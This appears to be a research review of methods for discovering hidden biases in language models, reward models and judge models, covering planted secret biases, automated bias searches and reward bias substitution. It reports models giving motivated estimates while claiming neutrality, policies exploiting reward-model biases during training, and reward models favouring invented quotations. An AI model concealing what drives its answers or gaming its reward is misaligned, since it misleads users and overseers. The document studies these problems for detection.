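To measure how often the method finds a known bias, the researchers planted biases in Gemma 3 27B through its instructions. In the secret version, they told the model to approve every loan application with a certain feature, reject all others, and never mention the feature. In the overt version, they told it to favour the feature and explain this in its reasoning. The 20 features, two versions and two directions of bias made 80 cases.

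| Planted bias | Correct result | Correct cases |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Reported as a hidden bias | 34 of 40 (85 percent) |
| Overt | Removed because the model cites it | 40 of 40 (100 percent) |
| Total | | 74 of 80 (92.5 percent) |

The method found 34 of the 40 secret biases and identified the direction of each. It missed the other six, even though the decisions had shifted significantly, because GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning as citing the feature.

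Unlike the accuracy gains that Du and colleagues relied on, this tests discovery directly, but it is an easy test. An instruction to always approve or reject should have a far larger effect than the 1.5 to 6.0 points found in ordinary models. The researchers also chose the 20 features from those the method had already proposed, so the test skips the step where an unexpected bias is most likely to be missed. It also includes no models known to be free of bias, so it cannot measure the rate of false findings.

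Five runs of the loan task with Gemma 3 12B did not contradict one another, which gives some reassurance about false findings. The method found a gender bias in all five runs, biases for good English and formal tone in four runs each, and a bias for minority ethnicity in two. A single run can therefore miss a bias that other runs find.

In another test, GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the variations for nine hiring features three times each. Each feature's effect on Gemma 3 12B had the same direction all three times, and the standard deviation of its size averaged 0.64 points. But for one of the gender features, the three effects were 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points. When effects are this small, the wording of the edits can change their size by a large proportion.

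### Effects of rewording

Changing a feature always changes some words, and a model may react to the new words for reasons unrelated to the feature. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this on 919 medical exam questions. The model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 percent of cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1 percent when they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone. The difference could easily be due to chance, although the first figure alone would have looked like strong evidence of gender bias.

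McNemar's test offers some protection because it checks whether flips are balanced between the two directions, not how many there are. A model that reacts unpredictably to any rewording should flip its decisions about equally often each way. But a paraphrase can push decisions in one direction, for instance by making an applicant sound more careful.

Yang and colleagues found that directional effects exceed those of paraphrases in some cases but not others. They retested 14 demographic contrasts, such as a Black applicant compared with a white one, in questions about high-stakes decisions. Some raw effects were substantial, and the largest multiplied the odds of a favourable decision by about 2.7, but none of the 14 was significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the words. In short biographies of professors and nurses, however, changing the person's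 gender to female made two models less inclined to answer "professor", and this effect clearly exceeded that of a paraphrase. The comparison can be too strict because a paraphrase may accidentally alter the meaning, so a feature may have an effect even if it doesn't exceed that of a paraphrase.

Arcuschin and colleagues did not compare their edits with paraphrases. Their best substitute was to vary the edits for gender, changing first names, pronouns or the words "male" and "female" before a job title. All the significant results pointed the same way, which would be unlikely if the models were reacting only to particular words. The finding on formal tone lacks this support because it is based on a single way of rewriting the applications.

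### Features that go untested, and legitimate ones

The method can't find a bias that o3 doesn't propose. Suppose a model approved more loans when the requested amount was a round number. A language model asked to imagine a biased loan officer might never propose this bias, so the method would miss it. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this limit inherent in automatic proposals. They note that people can add their own candidates, and suggest that a program could also refine the proposals over several rounds.

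Other features can't be tested because no edit can isolate them. o3 proposed the length or wordiness of a resume in three forms, and the quality filter rejected all three. GPT-4.1-mini had shortened resumes by removing accomplishments and whole descriptions of past work, so a preference for the longer version could have been sensible. Zheng and colleagues tested length separately by repeating a list in different words, but that method suits a chatbot's answer better than a resume. Length may well influence these hiring decisions, but the results don't show whether it does.

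The filter's accuracy is uncertain. One of the researchers rated 75 pairs by hand and came within one point of GPT-5.2's rating for 80 percent of them. That is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, because two people choosing ratings uniformly at random would meet it 52 percent of the time. It also treats a 3 and a 4 as agreement, although only the 4 counts towards passing the filter. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that some flawed variations probably remain and that the filter may have removed sound ones. They argue that flaws alone are unlikely to produce such consistent results across thousands of inputs and models from several companies. This argument is more persuasive for gender and race than for the language findings, which appear in few models and only one task each.

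Even a clean experiment can't show whether a feature should affect a decision. In another loan experiment, with an older model, Gemma 2 9B, the method flagged a hidden preference for applicants who asked for less money relative to their income. Lenders have good reason to share that preference, so the only objection would be that the model didn't mention it. Arcuschin and colleagues leave it to the user to judge whether a feature should matter, and describe each finding as a candidate for further audit.

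### Extending the test to free-form answers

All three tasks end in a yes-or-no decision. Arcuschin and colleagues say the method could handle open-ended tasks if another measurement replaced the decision, such as a quality rating, a toxicity score or a count of how often a response mentions something. The pairs would stay the same, but a numerical score would need a different paired test because McNemar's test handles only yes-or-no outcomes. They did not try this in their main evaluation.

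Later work has made this kind of measurement, but without proposing the biases automatically. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models questions whose answers are hard or impossible to check, and varied a detail that should have made no difference. One question was how many spots all living giraffes have in total. In one version, the user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold. In the other, the money would go to the good cause if the estimate was not above it. Most models gave different estimates in the two versions, and Claude models often revised theirs until it fell on the side that helped the good cause, while stating that they were being unbiased. The difference between versions shows that something other than evidence about giraffes influenced the estimates, even though the true number of spots is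 unknown.

In another test by Betley and colleagues, the model answered in text instead of giving a number. A user considering a less interesting job at another company asked for research on how much an interesting job matters. A judge model rated how strongly each response endorsed interest as a factor, and the researchers compared the ratings across different company names. Claude's answers showed a small bias towards its developer, Anthropic. The researchers chose which details to vary and developed most of the tests on Claude models, so the experiments show that paired comparisons can work without a standard answer, but not that a program could have found the biases.

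Findings from yes-or-no tasks may not carry over to free-form answers. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, of three models given gender questions adapted from BBQ, Mistral 7B was the most biased when choosing from fixed options and the least biased when answering freely. Free-form answers can also reveal bias that fixed options hide. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) compares open-ended responses to prompts that differ only in irrelevant demographic details, and reports failures that existing forced-choice tests miss. A search that works on loan approvals would therefore have to be repeated on free-form responses. Researchers have begun to do this with reward models and judges, whose scores already provide a measurement.

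## Finding biases in how free-form answers are scored

There is no standard answer for an essay or a reply in a conversation, so Sun and colleagues left the LIMA dialogues out of their debiasing. But if a model scores such texts, a program can search for biases in the scores. The program adds a feature to a response, has the model score both versions, and measures the difference. Arcuschin and colleagues compared pairs of loan applications in much the same way, but the outcome was a yes-or-no decision.

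Two kinds of model, reward models and judge models, score free-form answers. Developers train a reward model on human preferences to give each response a number, then use those numbers to train a language model. Researchers mostly use judge models for evaluation. Biases in a reward model can spread to the language model trained with it, because the language model tends to learn whatever raises its score.

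As with the comparisons of finished responses in Chatbot Arena, this kind of search finds the scorer's biases, not those of the dialogues or of the model that writes the responses. A reward model may even favour a feature that language models hardly ever produce, so training never reinforces it.

### Evolving a list of candidates

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. It led RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, at the time. They count a feature as a bias if the reward model favours it and a trusted judge does not. To measure this, a language model writes counterfactual variations of a response, so that y₁ has feature A and y₀ lacks it. For a prompt x and a reward r, the two measurements are

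R(A) = average of r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers y₁ to y₀

with a tie counting as half. A is a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stood in for more expensive human ratings.

The search runs separately on 20 topics, such as debugging Python code or asking a chatbot about its consciousness. Wang and colleagues wrote the topics by hand and had language models generate the prompts. They kept the topics narrow because a reward model's preferences can depend on the request. Turning a response into a list raised its score by 2.30 points when the user wanted a how-to guide, but by 0.02 on a broad mix of prompts.

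For each topic, six open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters answer the prompts, and the reward model scores their responses. Another language model then looks for features that distinguish high-scoring responses from low-scoring ones. To encourage it to look for faults, the researchers first reverse the scores, so that the highest-scoring response appears to be the worst, and ask what the apparently bad responses have in common. They don't tell it that they are looking for reward model biases, in case it repeats the well-known ones.

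The program measures R and J for each candidate and keeps those that best combine a high R with a low J. A language model writes four variations of each candidate kept, and the cycle repeats. After five rounds, the researchers tested the remaining candidates on new prompts, using rewriting models from three companies and applying a Bonferroni correction. They then removed duplicates by hand, along with features that people would not find undesirable.

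This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final test set, 10 of them had significant effects on both the reward model and the judge. Each of the two effects had to appear with at least two of the three rewriting models, but not necessarily the same two. The evidence is weaker for two of the ten, because only one model's rewrites both raised the reward and did worse with the judge. One of these two is Skywork-V2-8B's preference for responses that encourage conspiracy theorists to gather evidence.

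### Triple spaces and invented quotations

Skywork-V2-8B often gives higher scores to responses with three spaces between words. The search found this strange bias by accident, when one sampled response about politics contained a typo. The language model proposed spelling mistakes as a candidate, but the reward model turned out to give responses with them lower scores (R = −0.40). Later variations were doubled words (−0.76), extra spacing (0.91) and finally triple spaces (0.41).

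On the test set, triple spaces raised the reward by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriting model, while the judge preferred them in only 2 percent of pairs. Skywork-V2-8B is a Bradley-Terry model, in which a lead of d points corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) that people prefer the higher-scoring response. For a lead of 1.2 points, that probability is 77 percent.

The effect varies greatly by topic. Triple spaces raised scores by 2.37 points when users wanted support for a conspiracy theory but lowered them by 3.68 points in workplace emails. Averaged over all 20 topics, the effect is only 0.07 points, so a search across all topics at once would probably have missed it.

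The reward model also favoured responses with short, unsourced quotations from named officials or agencies when the question was about a plausible event that never happened. In one example, the original response merely declined to discuss a newspaper's corrections, and the rewrite added a denial from an invented editor. Such quotations raised the reward by 1.1 to 1.3 points, but the judge preferred them in only 8 to 18 percent of pairs. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader feature that they proposed themselves, specific but false details about the event, and found that it raised the reward by 2.52 points. The search had evidently found one case of a more general preference for invented evidence.

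### Planted biases and the value of repeated rounds

To test whether the search overlooks biases, Wang and colleagues planted three that a simple program can detect: openings such as "Sure", section headers and lists. They gave responses with a planted feature a bonus in one copy of the reward model. A second copy, which acted as the judge, gave those responses an equal penalty. They also added random noise to both scores. The test covered only the step that proposes the first candidates, with ten attempts per condition.

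The proposals often included the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. However, the language model may simply have been listing conspicuous features, mostly regardless of the scores, and all three planted features are conspicuous. Success depended strongly on how common the feature was, and was highest when many responses had it and many lacked it. A feature that is absent from the sample is unlikely to be among the first proposals. None of the sampled responses about politics had triple spaces, so finding that bias depended on the later variations.

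Wang and colleagues also compared their evolutionary search with best-of-N, in which the language model proposes all its candidates in a single round. Both methods tested 320 candidates per topic. They scored each method by adding up the strengths of the biases it confirmed, with a discount for any bias whose description resembled that of a stronger one. Five rounds scored highest, followed by three and then one. They ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any findings, so the advantage of repeated rounds is plausible but not firmly established.

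### Starting from known biases

A judge's mistakes can also suggest candidate biases, as they do in causal-guided active learning. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) provoke these mistakes on purpose. They start with a list of seven known biases and 2,985 pairs of responses from the original RewardBench, each with a better and a worse one. A teacher model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rewrites the worse response to fit a bias chosen at random from the list, while trying to preserve the response's conclusion. The judge under study then picks a response and explains its choice.

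Whenever the judge picks the worse response, Lai and colleagues have it elaborate on its mistaken explanation, hoping to reveal more of the underlying bias. The teacher reads the elaborations, names a bias for each and merges similar ones. It then tests each candidate bias on JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is objectively correct. The teacher adds the candidate bias to every wrong answer, and if the judge's error rate rises, it adds the candidate to the list for the next round. The process runs for at most four rounds.

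The table shows results for five of the seven judges. The last column averages the error rates over all the biases the method accepted.

| Judge | Accepted biases | Original error rate (%) | Error rate with biases added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6 | 53.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 41.7 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9 | 42.7 |

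These counts are probably too high because the method accepts any increase in errors. For Qwen3-8B, it accepted "moral licensing" when the error rate rose from 36.7 to 37.1 percent. In the last two rounds, the same judge's error rate was 37.1 percent without any added bias, so "moral licensing" would have failed there. A feature with no effect could pass about half the time by chance. This matters most for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which was close to guessing from the start and has the longest list. The list for Qwen3-8B also contains near-duplicates, such as "educational value bias" and "educational bias".

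Some effects are too large to dismiss in this way. Adding elaboration to the wrong answers raised Qwen3-8B's error rate by about 10 points. Lai and colleagues also checked whether rewriting had accidentally corrected wrong answers. The share of wrong answers that matched the right one rose only from 6.6 to 8.5 percent, which could explain at most a small part of the effect.

Length is a more serious alternative explanation. On RewardBench, the rewritten responses were about 30 percent longer, and Llama's error rate rose from 24.9 to 46.4 percent. When the researchers cut the responses back to roughly their original length, the error rate fell to 27.9 percent. Mistral's error rate rose from 34.7 to 54.7 percent, then fell to 36.1 percent after the cut. Most of the increase disappeared, but Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the main cause because some of it remained. Cutting the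 end of a response may also have removed the biased content, so the test cannot separate the two explanations. A better control would lengthen the wrong answers by the same amount without adding the candidate bias.

### Explanations that have to pass two edits

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model to explain a reward model's preferences. This explainer receives a prompt and two responses, and lists features that may account for the difference in their scores. It first learns from GPT-4o's explanations of 4,825 pairs. It then proposes features for 4,000 more pairs, and a program tests each proposal with two edits. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. Further training teaches the explainer to favour the kinds of explanation that pass both tests.

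He and colleagues tried this on three reward models, with 300 new pairs and three explanations per pair. For the reward model FsfairX, 48.4 percent of the best explainer's explanations passed both tests, compared with 35.6 percent for GPT-4o without the training. For the other two reward models, the figures were 41.4 and 45.3 percent, against 35.0 and 38.1 percent for GPT-4o. The training clearly helped, although more than half of the explanations still failed. Any change in the expected direction counts as a success, so if each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the reward, and the two results were independent, a quarter of the explanations would pass by chance.

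An edit can also change more than the feature it targets. In one example, the prompt is a question about why cattle can fly, and the proposed feature is answering directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response was muddled and at one point suggested that cattle have wings. Putting "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its reward from 0.30 to 3.03. This made the response more direct, but it also added a clear, correct answer, which a good reward model should score higher.

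He and colleagues gave the explainer 50 response pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a feature only if the reward model disagreed with the human preference for that pair and the feature passed both edits. GPT-5.5 then combined and filtered the remaining features, leaving six. The researchers illustrate these six with a question about a model whose expected accuracy is about 70 percent. The plain answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

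| Feature | Change to the plain answer |
|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the estimate in other words |
| Polished style | Replaces "expect" with "anticipate an accuracy level of" |
| Repeating the user's context | Mentions the earlier accuracy of 68 percent |
| Broader scope | Brings in other measures, such as precision and recall |
| Decisive wording | Replaces "can expect" with "should expect" |
| Stated confidence | Adds that the estimate is 80 to 90 percent certain |

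The evidence for these six features may be weak. If the reward model agreed with people on 70 percent of the pairs, for instance, only 15 pairs would remain to support all six. The search was also less open than He and colleagues suggest in calling it free of predefined bias categories. When they prompted for the explanations used to train the explainer, they named unnecessary length, "prestige language" and confidence as possible shortcuts. Three of the six features (padding, polished style and decisive wording) closely match these.

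The researchers then used the discovered features to retrain the reward models. GPT-4o added a feature to the worse response in a pair, and the reward model learned to keep preferring the better one. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such added features, rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 percent, so most of the gain did not depend on the discovered features. The features helped more on JudgeBiasBench, where accuracy rose from 69.0 to 74.5 percent with them and to 70.1 percent without them.

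### Deciding which preferences are undesirable

A reward model is meant to score answers with some features higher than others, so a change in score does not by itself show a bias. Each method needs another source of information to tell a bias from a sensible preference.

| Study | Source of the candidates | Basis for calling a feature undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Scored responses, then variations of the best candidates | Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavours it, and the researchers agree |
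| Lai and colleagues | Known biases and the judge's explanations of its mistakes | It makes the judge choose objectively wrong answers more often |
| He and colleagues | Differences between a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response | The reward model disagrees with a human preference, and GPT-5.5 keeps the feature |

Hardly anyone would defend a preference for triple spaces, but other findings are debatable. Skywork-V2-8B scored responses 2.5 to 3.2 points higher when they suggested that conspiracy theorists see a mental health professional if the topic was distressing them. Claude preferred such responses in only 17 to 26 percent of pairs, and Wang and colleagues list Skywork's preference as a bias. Some readers would find the suggestion condescending, while others would consider it harmless or kind.

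Lai and colleagues avoid such disagreements by using questions with correct answers, so the judge's mistakes are real ones. Still, preferring an answer with an explanation is reasonable when a reader can't check the answer. The preference leads to mistakes here because the teacher adds explanations only to wrong answers. The test also brings back the need for standard answers, so it cannot confirm biases in how a judge compares two love poems.

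Human preferences cover a wider range of responses, but each applies to a whole response rather than one feature. Suppose someone prefers a short correct answer to a polished wrong one, and the reward model scores the polished one higher. Both edits may show that polish raises the reward, but the person may have objected only to the error. So He and colleagues still rely on GPT-5.5 to decide which features have little to do with quality. Stated confidence is a difficult case because "80 to 90 percent certain" is useful information if the figure is well founded.

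Like any judge model, Claude may share biases with the model under study. The search would reject these shared biases, and the later check by hand can't restore them. For example, the reward model favoured responses that included a "What would change my view" sentence, but the judge's verdict depended on which model had rewritten the responses. The scores can't show whether the sentence is a real improvement or the judge partly shares the reward model's bias towards it. The planted biases don't help answer this question, because the artificial judge always opposed the reward model.

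Lai and colleagues provide some evidence that models from different companies share biases. They took ten biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B and added them to the wrong answers in JudgeBench. They kept only the versions that misled a larger Qwen model in both answer orders, then had people remove any in which the wrong answer had become equivalent to the correct one. GPT-4o's error rate was 74.7 percent on the remaining 1,178 pairs, compared with 36.7 percent on the original benchmark. Kimi K2's rose from 27.4 to 56.0 percent, and Doubao-Seed-1.6's from 11.9 to 20.4 percent. Part of the increase may come from the selection, which favours difficult questions, but difficulty alone would not make GPT-4o do much worse than guessing. A judge from another company is therefore not necessarily an independent check, although Doubao's result indicates that some judges are much less susceptible than others.

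### Known biases in leading reward models

Researchers have known about some biases for years without getting rid of them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for biases they had chosen in advance. Four were recent: Skywork-V2-8B, two related Skywork models built on Qwen, and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was older and based on DeBERTa.

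Fein and colleagues tested for length bias using school mathematics problems with three answers each: a concise correct one, a verbose correct one and an incorrect one. The concise and incorrect answers averaged 171 and 184 words, and the verbose ones 477. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. DeBERTa preferred the correct answer more often when it was verbose, while several of the newer models preferred it less often when it was verbose. The developers of those newer models had selected training data to prevent a preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can create the opposite bias.

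All five models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge, although the hedge was appropriate.

For sycophancy, the researchers used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. They then added a suggestion to the user's message and measured how often the reward model favoured agreement.

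| Reward model | Agreement with a wrong suggestion (%) | Agreement with a right suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |

These results also provide a check on the automatic search, because both teams studied Skywork-V2-8B. None of the 17 candidate biases from Wang and colleagues concerns hedging, and the closest to sycophancy is a preference for telling conspiracy theorists that their vigilance is responsible. The penalty for hedging looks like an obvious and pervasive bias, which is the kind Wang and colleagues believe their search probably didn't miss. However, Fein and colleagues mostly used factual and mathematical questions, unlike Wang and colleagues, so the search may have had little opportunity to find this penalty.

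Fein and colleagues tried to correct the biases inside the reward models. For hedging, they subtracted the average hidden state of direct answers from that of hedged ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p. They then removed a hidden state's component along p before the model calculated the reward:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Setting α = 1 removes the whole component along that direction. The correction reduced the biases for length and against hedging, and it reduced position bias in three of the five models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed. It fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent with the length correction and stayed at 70.1 percent with the hedging correction.

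Fein and colleagues could not use this treatment to reduce sycophantic agreement with wrong suggestions without losing some agreement with right ones or causing another problem. The models seem to represent agreement together with information they need to judge correctness. The team also found that rewards depend slightly on how closely a response matches the typical style of particular language models. Most of these correlations are weak, averaging about 0.1 in size, though some reach 0.2 to 0.4. The researchers expect that it would be hard to separate such a style from content with a simple linear correction.

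### When training exploits another bias

Removing one bias from a reward model does not stop a language model from exploiting others during training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this with Skywork-V2-8B. They used its rewards to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps, after subtracting a penalty for length:

r′ = r − λn/100

Here n is the number of tokens in the response. They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each value.

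| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

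Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as a shift from one bias to another: the model can no longer gain reward through length, so it gains reward by sounding confident. This fits Fein and colleagues' finding that the same reward model favors direct answers. A simpler possibility is that the length penalty encourages the model to drop hedges because they take up words, even if the reward model doesn't reward confidence. Short answers may also leave less room to work out a fact, which could explain why accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4. To separate these explanations, researchers could apply the same length penalty with a reward model that doesn't favor confidence. In either case, someone who checked only the length would have considered the correction a success.

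A proof in the paper shows that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably detect this problem, even if the true quality of every response is known. In the proof, the reward is the sum of three features: length, another irrelevant feature such as confidence, and quality. The correction removes length from this sum. In the starting model's responses, each feature has variance 1, and quality is uncorrelated with confidence. Training balances the reward against a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the starting model. The correction then changes average confidence by −ρ_c/β and average quality by −ρ_q/β, where ρ_c and ρ_q are the correlations of length with confidence and quality in the starting model's responses. The table shows four cases with β = 1.

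| ρ_c | ρ_q | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Lamparth and colleagues' name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four cases differ only in the starting model. They share the reward model, the correction and the test responses, so every score calculated from those responses is the same. "Substitution" here means any change in another irrelevant feature when quality does not improve, so it includes the third row, where confidence falls. If ρ_c were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

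Researchers can tell the four cases apart by measuring quality and the other features in responses from models trained with and without the correction. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two or more starting models. Selecting the highest-scoring of many responses can substitute for full training and takes less compute. These checks cover only the features that someone has decided to measure.

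Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to establish that a correction had succeeded. Twelve measured an improvement after training or selection, but not the effect on other irrelevant features. The team also retested a published method that adjusts rewards for length. Across all prompts, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, three of the five reward models ended up with a stronger correlation, now in favour of short responses. The linear correction from Fein and colleagues did better in the retest. It improved the selected responses for four of the five reward models but made them worse for the other one.
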